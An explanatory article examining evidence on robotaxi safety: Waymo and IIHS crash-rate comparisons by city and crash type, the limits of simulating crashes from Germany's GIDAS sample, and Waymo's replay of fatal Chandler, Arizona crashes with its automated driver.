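Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called Teoh and Kidd's study independent. That description fits its authors and method, but the mileage came from Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. The study is best seen as a second analysis of largely the same raw data. It makes it less likely that a mistake in Waymo's calculations explains the result, but it can't reveal crashes or miles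 that Waymo reported wrongly.

### Why the San Francisco figures differ

Across all cities combined, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS researchers found 81% fewer. This close agreement is partly luck, because the two studies' results differ in every city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, and its last column gives the IIHS result for all police-reportable crashes.

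| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's data to June 2026 (human / Waymo) | Difference | Injury crashes, IIHS data to 2024 (human / Waymo) | Difference | All reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 / 0.56 | −71% | 1.33 / 0.25 | −81% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 / 0.67 | −90% | 1.27 / 0.31 | −76% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 / 0.86 | −65% | 1.73 / 0.39 | −77% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 / 0.52 | −84% | 1.42 / 0 | −100% | +4% |
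| Atlanta | 6.44 / 0.81 | −87% | – | – | – |
| All | 3.77 / 0.67 | −82% | 1.49 / 0.28 | −81% | −68% |

One study found a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction there in reportable crashes of every severity, but a 76% reduction in injury crashes, so most of the gap between the 90% and 35% figures comes from comparing different outcomes.

The 35% reduction in San Francisco is probably an underestimate because, as Waymo notes, police in California systematically underreport crashes with only property damage. The IIHS figures are consistent with this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the police-reported human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If the proportion in San Francisco were also 29%, the human rate there would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate would be 65% lower. The 65%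 is probably too high, since Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300 and California only above $1,000. Streetsblog SF (2026) also suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the city's result.

Chance could also have affected the 35% reduction. It is based on 25 Waymo crashes where about 38 were expected, which is compatible with a true reduction of between 4% and 58%.

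The remaining difference, between estimates of 76% and 90% fewer injury crashes, comes mainly from the benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark injury-crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS rate. The correction for underreporting explains some of that, but without it Waymo's benchmark would still be 3.6 times as high. Geography must explain much of the rest. Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, and its benchmark gives most weight to the streets they used. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland. It is hard to tell whether geography accounts for the full difference. Teoh and colleagues also noticed sudden changes in the official mileage for San Francisco and Phoenix in 2024, which may be errors.

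Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive, although it needs more modelling. The IIHS benchmark is simpler, but its injury figure for San Francisco is based on only five Waymo crashes. That count is compatible with a true reduction of 43% to 92%, a range that includes Waymo's figure of 90%.

San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result because it accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Excluding it lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 73%. Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. A larger percentage reduction in one city therefore does not mean that Waymo drives better there.

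The odd result for Austin is also due to small numbers. Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there by the end of 2024 and had two reportable crashes, almost exactly the average for human drivers over that distance. With one crash fewer, its crash rate would have been 48% below the human average. Waymo's lack of serious-injury crashes in Atlanta is no more informative, because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

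### Which crashes fell most and least

Waymo also divides its injury crashes by type. These are the main groups:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
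| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes account for the largest part of the improvement over human drivers. They make up about 40% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, and Waymo has almost none. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Excluding front-to-rear crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 89%.

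The IIHS study suggests why. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymos hit the car in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Waymo's rate of striking another car was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being struck was only 40% lower. A car can avoid hitting the one ahead by keeping its distance and braking in time, but it has much less control over the driver behind.

Waymo has some control over how often its cars are struck, since needless braking leads to more rear-end crashes. The data show no sign of an excess of these crashes, but they don't rule one out. With 13 crashes, the 95% range for Waymo's rate of being struck runs from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it.

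The airbag data suggest the same thing. Among crashes where any airbag deployed, Waymo's own airbags deployed in about a sixth, compared with about two thirds for human drivers. In a typical rear-end crash, the front airbags are more likely to deploy in the car behind, so this difference would make sense if most of Waymo's remaining crashes involve another vehicle running into it.

The two studies appear to disagree about cyclists. In Waymo's study, its vehicles had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of reportable cyclist crashes 19% above the human rate, but they counted only three crashes, and the range ran from 62% below to 269% above. The federal order also required companies to report even trivial contact with a cyclist, which few people would report to the police. Waymo's study is the better guide because its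 sample is much larger.

### Who wrote the comparison

Waymo's own staff choose the methods, define the outcomes and publish the results. Quartz (2026) reported that critics want more independent evaluation. Waymo replies that its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, that it follows the RAVE checklist and that anyone can download the data. Federal law requires Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and NHTSA can investigate if a company seems to be leaving crashes out.

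The mileage has no such protection, because no national rule requires companies to report it. However, a modest error would hardly affect the result. If Waymo's true mileage were 10% lower than it says, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

Analysts quoted by Quartz pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so their crash record is weak evidence about their safety on other roads. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports a less sensible objection by the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, that Waymo's entire mileage was about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. This is wrong as a statistical argument, because the human total hardly affects the precision of the comparison.

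### Average drivers and better ones

The benchmark averages over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. Waymo argues that this average is the right comparison for measuring how its service changes current safety. It also argues that calculating a separate rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records.

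Both points are fair, but neither shows how Waymo compares with a good driver. The size of the difference helps a little. Human drivers would have had 5.6 times as many injury crashes as Waymo, so a group of better drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to beat it. Some careful drivers in modern cars may well have such a rate, but the crash data can't identify them. Waymo makes this comparison in simulation, using a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road.

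Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo reports 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Newer cars and differences in who drives them therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

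Liability claims also avoid police underreporting, but they leave out most crashes in which another driver rear-ends a Waymo, which is still the most common kind of Waymo crash. Waymo also helped conduct the study, which covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

A large reduction in crash rates does not settle whether the cars are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues say this about their own results, and Waymo agrees. The company uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether to release new software.

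### Hours and roads

Human crash rates are higher late at night, but neither study could adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are yearly totals. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If the difference reflects more night driving by Waymo, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The difference could also mean that Waymo does relatively worse at night. Distinguishing between these explanations would require mileage by hour.

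Speed may bias the comparison in the other direction. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's, were on roads with limits above 45 mph. The police records lack a speed limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes, but that can't account for the gap. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways, but their benchmark includes other fast roads that Waymo probably uses much less, and crashes at higher speeds cause worse injuries. Waymo's weighting by location only partly corrects for this, because a busy main road and a quiet side street can lie in the same half-mile cell.

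Motorways are missing from both comparisons, and so is snow, which hardly ever falls where Waymo operates.

### Empty cars and remote help

Robotaxis often drive empty on their way to a passenger or a depot, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19% involved a reported or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars.

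Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. The airbag argument is a good one. Empty cars also seem to explain only a small part of the difference. By a rough calculation, if the empty cars in the IIHS data had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

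Whether to correct for the empty seat depends on the question. Someone asking how well the software avoids dangerous impacts should correct for it. A city that wants fewer injuries on its streets can count the empty seat as a benefit, provided the service does not create too much extra traffic. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its advantage, but the increase calculated from its own figures is much larger. At their present crash rate, Waymo cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replace to be involved in as many injury crashes as the cars they replaced. That calculation ignores any effect of the extra traffic on other drivers.

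The crash rates also reflect the work of Waymo's remote staff, who give the software extra information in confusing situations. Waymo argues that the cars are still autonomous and says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Pedestrians' safety depends on how the whole service performs, so a company with similar software but fewer or less capable remote staff could not assume that it would have the same crash rate.

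### Deaths and near misses

Neither study has enough data for firm conclusions about deaths. The federal reports that Teoh and colleagues examined included no fatal crashes. At the average human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced only about one fatal crash, so having none would not be unusual even at that rate.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, made this criticism of the IIHS results in an article carried by Webull. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh called crash rates one of many ways to measure safety, though a very important one. A car that fails to notice a hazard doesn't raise its crash rate unless it hits something. Over hundreds of millions of miles, a frequent fault of this kind should cause some crashes, but a rare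 or recent one might not have caused any yet.

### Tesla's miles between crashes

Other companies publish much less. Tesla reports the average number of miles between crashes, which the RAVE checklist advises against because it makes improvements hard to compare. For example, an increase of 250,000 miles between crashes means 25% fewer crashes per mile if the starting average is 750,000 miles, but 50% fewer if it is 250,000.

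The larger problem with Tesla's figures is that they mostly describe driver assistance, with a person watching the road and ready to take over, so they reflect the human and the software together. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* describes the weaknesses of national averages as a benchmark, which apply here too. Waymo's comparison matches the roads and crash definitions more closely, and the Waymo cars in it have no human driver.

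Tesla's robotaxis would be a closer match for Waymo's. Tesla must report their crashes under the same federal order, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo provides that figure voluntarily and other companies do not. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make every company report its driverless and supervised miles separately, by month and location.

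## Simulating crashes from Germany's in-depth accident sample

To estimate a system's benefit before it is on the road, engineers take crashes that human drivers have had, simulate them with the system in one of the cars, and see which crashes still happen. They call this counterfactual simulation because it repeats a real event with one element changed. Many of these crashes come from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS). Most published tests with this sample concern automatic emergency braking, but the sample's limits matter at least as much for an automated driving system (ADS).

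### How a crash enters the sample

The Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) runs GIDAS with a research association of the German car industry. Investigators have studied crashes around Hannover since 1973, and a second team started around Dresden in 1999. The goal is 1,000 injury crashes a year in each region, according to Pfeiffer and Schmidt's *Statistical and Methodological Foundations of the GIDAS Accident Survey System*, and BASt's *Accident research* puts the actual total at about 2,000 a year. The database now holds more than 42,000 crashes, according to VUFO, a Dresden company that analyses them.

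The teams work in set shifts, seven days a week. A crash qualifies if it happens in the study area during a shift and injures somebody. *Expansion of GIDAS Sample Data* explains that a team goes to the first qualifying crash reported by the police and spends about an hour there. If more crashes happen in the meantime, the team goes to the most recent one when it is free again. A crash in a busy hour is therefore less likely to enter the sample than one on a quiet night.

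For each crash the investigators record more than 2,500 parameters, from the paths of the vehicles to each person's injuries.

The study aims to represent all police-recorded injury crashes in the two areas, but VUFO says it includes too few minor ones, for two reasons. Some people see a doctor only hours or days later, and by then the team has gone to another crash. The police control room also sometimes fails to notify the team, usually because it does not yet know how badly anyone is hurt, so the team is more likely to hear about serious crashes.

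### The last five seconds

The Pre-Crash Matrix, a data format that VUFO developed for its project partners in 2011, makes crash reconstructions usable in a simulator. According to VUFO's *GIDAS Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM)*, version 5.0 has been public since 2019 and works for any crash or scenario database. Analysts start from a digital sketch of the site and simulate how the vehicles moved. *Standardized pre-crash-scenarios in digital format on the basis of the VUFO simulation* describes the resulting tables, which record the surroundings, the road users and their motion for up to five seconds before the first collision. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022) report in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* that 9,729 crashes were available in this format by February 2018.

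To test an emergency-braking system, the simulator moves both vehicles along their reconstructed paths. At each time step, the system checks whether a collision is close enough to justify braking. Once the system triggers, the simulator calculates the equipped car's motion from the system's braking and keeps the other vehicle on its original path. The crash is then either avoided or happens at a new speed. An injury risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury at each level of crash severity, converts the new speed into an expected number of injuries.

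Five seconds are enough to test emergency braking, but too short to show how often an ADS would get into such conflicts.

The matrix gives positions every hundredth of a second, but the reconstruction is much less certain than this interval suggests. In *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Wu (2026) warns that without detailed recordings the result may depend more on the analysts' software and assumptions than on the real event. Recorders in the cars help, but Olleja and colleagues note that these devices often store speed only one to five times a second, which leaves the moment of impact uncertain by at least a fifth of a second.

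Errors of that size can change the impact speed substantially. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared and hits an obstacle 10 metres later, at about 21 km/h. If the driver had braked a fifth of a second later, the impact speed would have been about 32 km/h. An analyst who gets the start of braking wrong therefore gives the tested system an easier or harder problem than the real driver had.

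### From the sample to a national claim

*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes how a typical study uses two kinds of crash data. In-depth cases show what the system would do in each crash, and official statistics show how many such crashes happen nationwide.

The analyst begins by selecting the cases in which the system could help. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) did this for a system that brakes at junctions and receives radio messages from other vehicles. It kept only crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the side of another, which represent about 45,000 injury crashes a year in Germany. Further filters reduced this number to 9,600, or about 3% of all injury crashes in the country, which is the most that even a perfect system of this kind could prevent.

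The analyst next simulates each selected crash with and without the system, then weights the results so that the sample matches the national mix of crashes. For example, a hypothetical system avoids 90% of type A crashes and 30% of type B. Type A makes up 70% of the sample but only 40% of the country's crashes, and all other crashes are type B. Weighting then lowers the estimated share of crashes avoided from 72% to 54%.

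| | Type A | Type B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the sample | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Avoided in simulation | 630 | 90 | 720 (72%) |
| The same 1,000 crashes in national proportions | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Avoided after weighting | 360 | 180 | 540 (54%) |

Each crash gets a weight equal to its type's share of national crashes divided by that type's share of the sample. Here the weight is 0.57 for type A and 2 for type B. If the country has 100,000 such crashes a year, the weighted estimate is 54,000 crashes avoided, compared with 72,000 without weighting.

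Weighting also reduces precision somewhat. Because 300 of the crashes count double, the 1,000 cases are about as informative as 700 with equal weights.

Weighting also corrects only for the characteristics that the analyst chose to match. If the teams mostly recorded the slower type B crashes, the figure of 30% is wrong, and weighting by type will not correct it. Weighting also cannot add a kind of crash that is missing from the sample. The international standards body ISO (2024) has published a specification meant to make simulated safety assessments comparable, but two studies that follow it can still share the same gap in their data.

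### Crashes in which nobody was hurt

GIDAS leaves out every crash without an injury. This is mostly harmless for claims about injury crashes, but it becomes a problem when someone makes a claim about all crashes or uses GIDAS to check a set of artificial crashes that includes minor ones.

Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*. The team, from Chalmers and Volvo Cars, wanted to test a crash-causation model, which generates crashes by simulating the mistakes that lead to them. They started with 103 German rear-end crashes from 2008 to 2022. They removed the following driver's braking from each crash, so that the car kept a constant speed, and then used the model to set when and how hard it braked.

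In the model, drivers crash because they look away, follow too closely, brake too gently or are too sleepy to react. A driver watching the road responds once the image of the car ahead is growing by 20% per second, which at a steady closing speed is five seconds before contact. A driver looking elsewhere at that moment starts braking half a second after looking back at the road. Glance lengths come from recordings of everyday driving, and braking strengths from 45 recorded crashes. The researchers assumed that sleepy drivers cause 10% of rear-end crashes. They also gave each original crash the same total weight, regardless of how many variants they generated from it.

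The average delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact, was 18.5 km/h in the GIDAS crashes and 10.3 km/h in the generated ones. Much of that gap arises because the model also produces minor bumps, which GIDAS excludes.

To make the comparison fair, Bärgman and colleagues estimated the chance that a crash of a given severity would injure someone and so qualify for GIDAS. They used Swedish insurance data on 912 people in crashes with high repair costs, 43% of whom were unhurt, and an older estimate that at least 70% of all rear-end crashes cause only property damage. They added the missing minor crashes partly by hand, assuming crashes become steadily rarer as severity rises. The resulting formula gives a crash with a delta-v of 5 km/h a 13% chance of qualifying, and one at 15 km/h a 92% chance. Applying the formula to the generated crashes raised their average delta-v from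 10.3 to 15.5 km/h.

Selection therefore explains nearly two thirds of the original difference, leaving about 3 km/h unexplained. The split depends on rough assumptions, but varying the share of damage-only crashes from 55% to 85% moved the average by only about 2 km/h.

Injury risk curves removed less of the bias than the researchers had expected, given that low-speed crashes rarely cause serious injuries. Without the correction for selection, the predicted share of people with serious injuries was still 21% lower than with it.

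The model is better evidence of how severe crashes are than of how often they happen. Replacing one set of glance recordings with another more than doubled the number of generated crashes, from 4,059 to 9,245, but barely changed their severity. Matching the severity of real crashes also did not guarantee an accurate estimate of how well a safety system works. A prototype emergency-braking system from Volvo avoided 96 of the 103 real crashes but looked considerably less effective on the generated ones. That comparison is weak because only seven real crashes were left, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the system's software is proprietary.

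### Near-crashes and ordinary driving

Many countries have no in-depth crash database, while recordings of normal traffic are cheap and plentiful. Olleja and colleagues tested whether such recordings could replace real crash data. They compared 134 rear-end collisions on German motorways with 378 crashes generated from drone videos of ordinary German motorway traffic and 131 generated from near-crashes in a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving.

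To turn a safe event into a crash, they held the car behind at a constant speed once the car in front began to brake, as if the driver behind had fallen asleep. They ran two emergency-braking systems on all three sets. The basic system brakes just before braking would be too late to prevent a crash. The other waits until the driver can no longer steer comfortably around the car ahead, which should reduce unnecessary braking.

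| Source of the crashes | Crashes simulated | Remaining with the basic system | Remaining with the system that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real German crashes | 134 | 22 (84% avoided) | 34 (75% avoided) |
| American near-crashes | 131 | 12 (91% avoided) | 20 (85% avoided) |
| Ordinary German motorway traffic | 378 | 11 (97% avoided) | 41 (89% avoided) |

Both systems did best on the crashes made from ordinary driving because those crashes were the easiest to avoid. In 89% of them, the cars' speeds differed by no more than 10 km/h at the start. The same was true of 75% of the crashes made from near-crashes but only 13% of the real ones. In many real crashes, a fast car came up behind a slow or stopped one. The videos, which covered only about 17 hours, contained hardly any situations like that.

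The near-crashes were more useful for comparing the two systems. Choosing the system that brakes later increased the number of remaining crashes by 55% in the German cases and by 66% in the near-crash set, but nearly quadrupled it in the set from ordinary driving. An engineer could therefore use near-crashes, but not a few hours of normal traffic, to estimate roughly how much protection is lost by braking later.

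The comparison has some weaknesses. The American events came from all kinds of roads, and many of the real German drivers braked before impact, but none of the drivers in the generated crashes did. One of the three researchers works for Autoliv, which makes safety equipment and helped to fund the study. Still, the result did not favour a cheaper substitute for crash data. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a thesis by Olleja (2026), also concludes that generated crashes can lead to inaccurate estimates of a system's benefit.

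Researchers can also use near-crashes to estimate how often a system brakes when it should not, which they can't do with GIDAS because it contains only crashes. When Olleja and colleagues replayed the 131 American near-crashes with the drivers' own reactions restored, the basic system braked in 28 and the other in about 25. They counted all of these as false alarms, although some were dangerous enough to justify braking.

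### Older cars and other places

A database built up over two decades contains many cars without modern safety equipment. Bärgman and colleagues call these the crashes of "yesterday". Simulating a new system on them gives it credit for crashes that newer cars already avoid. Suppose the system would prevent 70 of 100 old crashes, but the emergency braking now fitted to most new cars would prevent 40 of those 70. Among new cars only 60 crashes remain, and the new system prevents 30 of them. Its benefit for a buyer choosing between two new cars is 50%, not 70%.

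The sample's location is less of a problem within Germany, because the two study areas have close to the national mix of road types, crash severities and road users. VUFO still usually weights the data before drawing national conclusions. Applying the results abroad is harder because roads, vehicles and driving habits differ, and researchers can use another country's official statistics to correct only for the differences those statistics record. A company that operates in a single city may do better to simulate local crashes, as Waymo did with fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona.

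### Making generated crashes representative

Recent work tries to combine databases that have different gaps. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024), which became part of Wu's thesis, aims to cover rear-end crashes from light contact to fatal collisions. Wu uses GIDAS, American crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and recordings of everyday driving, which include minor crashes. The method describes every event with the same few variables and weights the sources to form one reference dataset. It then generates new crashes from the data's statistical pattern and weights them to match the reference dataset.

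Anyone using such crashes needs to know how closely they must match real ones. An ordinary significance test is a poor guide, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough simulated crashes, while a large one may not if there are few real crashes. Wu asks the analyst to state beforehand how large a difference would matter for the assessment. A Bayesian calculation then gives the probability that the true difference is smaller than that. For example, an analyst might accept the generated crashes if their share of impacts above 50 km/h is very probably within two percentage points of the real share. This makes the standard explicit, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and the real data must be representative. So far the method covers only rear-end crashes in which nobody steers.

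*Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) addresses the same gap by estimating how many low-speed crashes are missing from an American in-depth database. Without those cases, injury risk curves are fitted to too few uninjured people and make crashes look more dangerous than they are.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which generates a wider range of crashes and divides each into four stages: the driver forms an intention, notices the risk, makes an emergency response and crashes. The paper reports that the timing of these stages and the mix of sixteen crash types match real crashes more closely than those produced by competing methods. This shows that the generator has learned its reference data well, but if those data contain too few minor crashes, its output will too.

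### Human crashes as a guide to automated driving

Thomas Winkle, a German engineer who has worked in accident research, argued in a 2016 book chapter that developers should use crash data throughout the design and validation of automated vehicles, combining in-depth cases with police, traffic and weather data covering whole regions. From 2016 to 2019, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes in the German research project PEGASUS developed methods for approving automated driving on motorways. They planned a shared scenario database that would include accident data as well as recorded traffic and test drives.

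Crash data are useful for design. *Simulation of real pre crash accident scenarios using German in-depth accident study* suggests plotting where the other road user was at each moment before the impact, which shows engineers the range and field of view a sensor needs. Crash data also give developers test situations that their own engineers didn't think of, and show which situations injure the most people.

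Simulations of GIDAS crashes are weaker as proof of safety because every case in the database is one that a human driver failed to avoid. GIDAS leaves out the far larger number of situations that people handle without a crash, and an ADS might fail in some of those, for example by braking hard for a shadow or misreading a police officer's hand signal. Suppose an ADS avoids 90 of 100 human crashes but causes 30 of a new kind. Replaying the human crashes would show a 90% reduction, but the total would fall by only 60%.

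Researchers accept this limit. Wu says this kind of assessment starts from an existing conflict and does not cover how conflicts arise in continuous driving. Olleja and colleagues say that counterfactual simulation is not meant to predict future crash rates, and that analysts usually just carry over the old frequency of each type of crash. This approach is reasonable for emergency braking but not for an ADS, whose developer also has to look for dangerous behaviour in ordinary traffic, where there is no human crash to start from.

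## Replaying fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with an automated driver

In March 2021 Waymo published a counterfactual simulation of its automated driving system (ADS), the Waymo Driver, which does all the driving itself. The simulation placed the ADS in virtual copies of fatal crashes from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo already ran a driverless taxi service. Claims Journal (2021) called it a company white paper, and the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* published it that December. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, asked whether the ADS would have started any of these crashes and whether it could have avoided the ones somebody else started.

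### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

Arizona's records list 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. *Replaying real life*, Waymo's summary of the study, explains that the period ends in 2017 because records of later crashes might have been incomplete. The researchers asked three public agencies for police reports, photographs, witness statements and data from recorders in the cars. They received material on 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed too much.

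For each remaining crash, the researchers gave a role to each of the first two parties to collide. The initiator made the first unexpected move, and the responder had to react to it. When a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, for example, the turning driver is normally the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder. The roles do not indicate legal fault. A crash with only one party has an initiator and no responder.

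| | Initiators | Responders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two parties in the 91 crashes | 90 | 76 | 166 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers | −26 | −30 | −56 |
| Roads that were unmapped, altered or had a limit above 45 mph | −12 | −7 | −19 |
| Simulated | 52 | 39 | 91 |

These 91 simulations came from 72 crashes. In 19 of the crashes the ADS replaced each driver in turn, and in the other 53 it replaced only one. When a car hit a motorcyclist, the ADS could replace only the car's driver, because Waymo's system doesn't operate motorcycles.

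An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who the client was or what the reconstructions were for. This protects the study against bias in Waymo's favour, but not against honest mistakes. Waymo then loaded the reconstructions into its simulator, which had a three-dimensional map of each site, including trees, poles and buildings. The simulator imitated the range, field of view and delays of the car's sensors, and ran the version of the driving software that Waymo had on the road at the time.

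### Placing the car so that it still meets the other one

Replacing a driver is hard because the automated driving system (ADS) drives differently from the start. Scanlon and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary crash at a stop sign. The speeds and distances below are invented.

Suppose a driver doing 50 mph on a road with a 40 mph limit collides with a car that has come out of a side street without stopping at the stop sign. To replace the speeding driver in a simulation, an engineer might start the ADS where that driver was five seconds before the impact, about 112 metres away. But the ADS keeps to 40 mph, so it reaches the junction 1.25 seconds later than the speeding driver did. By then the other car, crossing at 10 metres per second, is 12.5 metres further on, and the ADS passes behind it. The simulation would count this as an avoided crash even if the ADS could not detect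 other cars.

Waymo's alignment procedure has six stages to prevent this:

1. The engineers load the reconstructed crash and check it.
2. They find where the speeding driver was during any evasive action, such as braking 20 metres before the junction.
3. They remove the braking and extend the earlier motion, so that the car carries on at 50 mph as if the side street were empty.
4. They calculate where and when the two cars would have met if neither driver had reacted.
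5. They simulate the ADS without the other car and time its approach so that, at its own speed, it would reach the meeting point at the same moment. Five seconds earlier it is now 89 metres away instead of 112.
6. They move the starting point back until the other car is out of sensor range, then run the whole scenario. The ADS can react as it normally would, while the other car keeps to its path whatever happens.

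The procedure is right to remove misses that are due only to lucky timing. A slower car would have missed this particular driver, but on another day it would have arrived in front of a driver whom the speeding car missed. Over many trips, good and bad timing should roughly cancel out.

The replays estimate only the chance of a crash once the ADS has met the conflict. The sum that connects the two kinds of evidence also needs the number of encounters per mile, which has to come from elsewhere. An ADS that avoids 82% of these crashes would therefore not necessarily have 82% fewer of them per mile.

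Even after the alignment, the ADS has one advantage, which is that it obeys the speed limit. A car needs 36% less distance to brake to a stop from 40 mph than from 50 mph, so some of the benefit comes from the lower speed and not from reacting well. It seems fair to count this, since the ADS would obey the limit on a real road too. In other cases the procedure may be too strict. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a driver may have pulled out only because the oncoming car was speeding, and the conflict might never arise with an ADS.

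The test is much easier when the ADS replaces the initiator, because removing that driver also removes the cause of the crash. If the original driver ran a red light, the engineers timed the ADS's approach with an artificial green light, then switched the light back to red for the actual test, in which the ADS only had to stop. If the original driver drifted off the road, they matched the moment of the drift, and the ADS only had to stay in its lane.

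### What the ADS did in each role

The ADS avoided all 52 crashes as the initiator and 32 of 39 (82%) as the responder. It mitigated another four (10%), which still happened but with a lower estimated risk of serious injury. The remaining three (8%) were unchanged.

| Crash type | Initiator, all avoided | Responder, avoided | Responder, mitigated | Responder, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
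| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | – | – | – |
| Front-to-rear | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the initiator cases called for ordinary competent driving. In 24 of them the ADS had to wait for a safe gap before turning or crossing, in 13 it had to stop at a red light, and in 10 it had to stay in its lane.

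As the responder, the ADS avoided 20 crashes without an urgent manoeuvre and needed one to avoid the other 12. Scanlon and colleagues define an urgent manoeuvre as braking harder than 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity, or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. Waymo claims in its summary that the ADS avoided the "vast majority" of responder crashes smoothly, which somewhat overstates a result of 20 out of 32.

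All four mitigated crashes involved someone turning left in front of the ADS at the last moment. In the best case, the ADS cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst case, where the turning vehicle was a motorcycle, it cut the impact speed only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the ADS. The ADS was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away on a green light in another, and driving at a steady speed in the third.

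The 82% success rate is based on only 39 responder cases. If these were a random sample of such crashes, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 91%.

### National samples and local ones

The sample is small because of a trade-off that Scanlon and colleagues call the operational design domain (ODD) dilemma. A national database has many crashes, but a lot of them happened on roads the ADS will never use. Crashes from the service area are more relevant, but there are so few that some important kinds may be missing by chance.

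The mix of crashes can differ greatly from place to place. In federal records for 2010 to 2018, single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of fatal crashes in the Phoenix area than in the rest of the country, while crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals made up a larger share. Chandler also had proportionally more crossing and turning crashes than its neighbours. As with the German data, these differences can change the share of crashes that a system appears to avoid.

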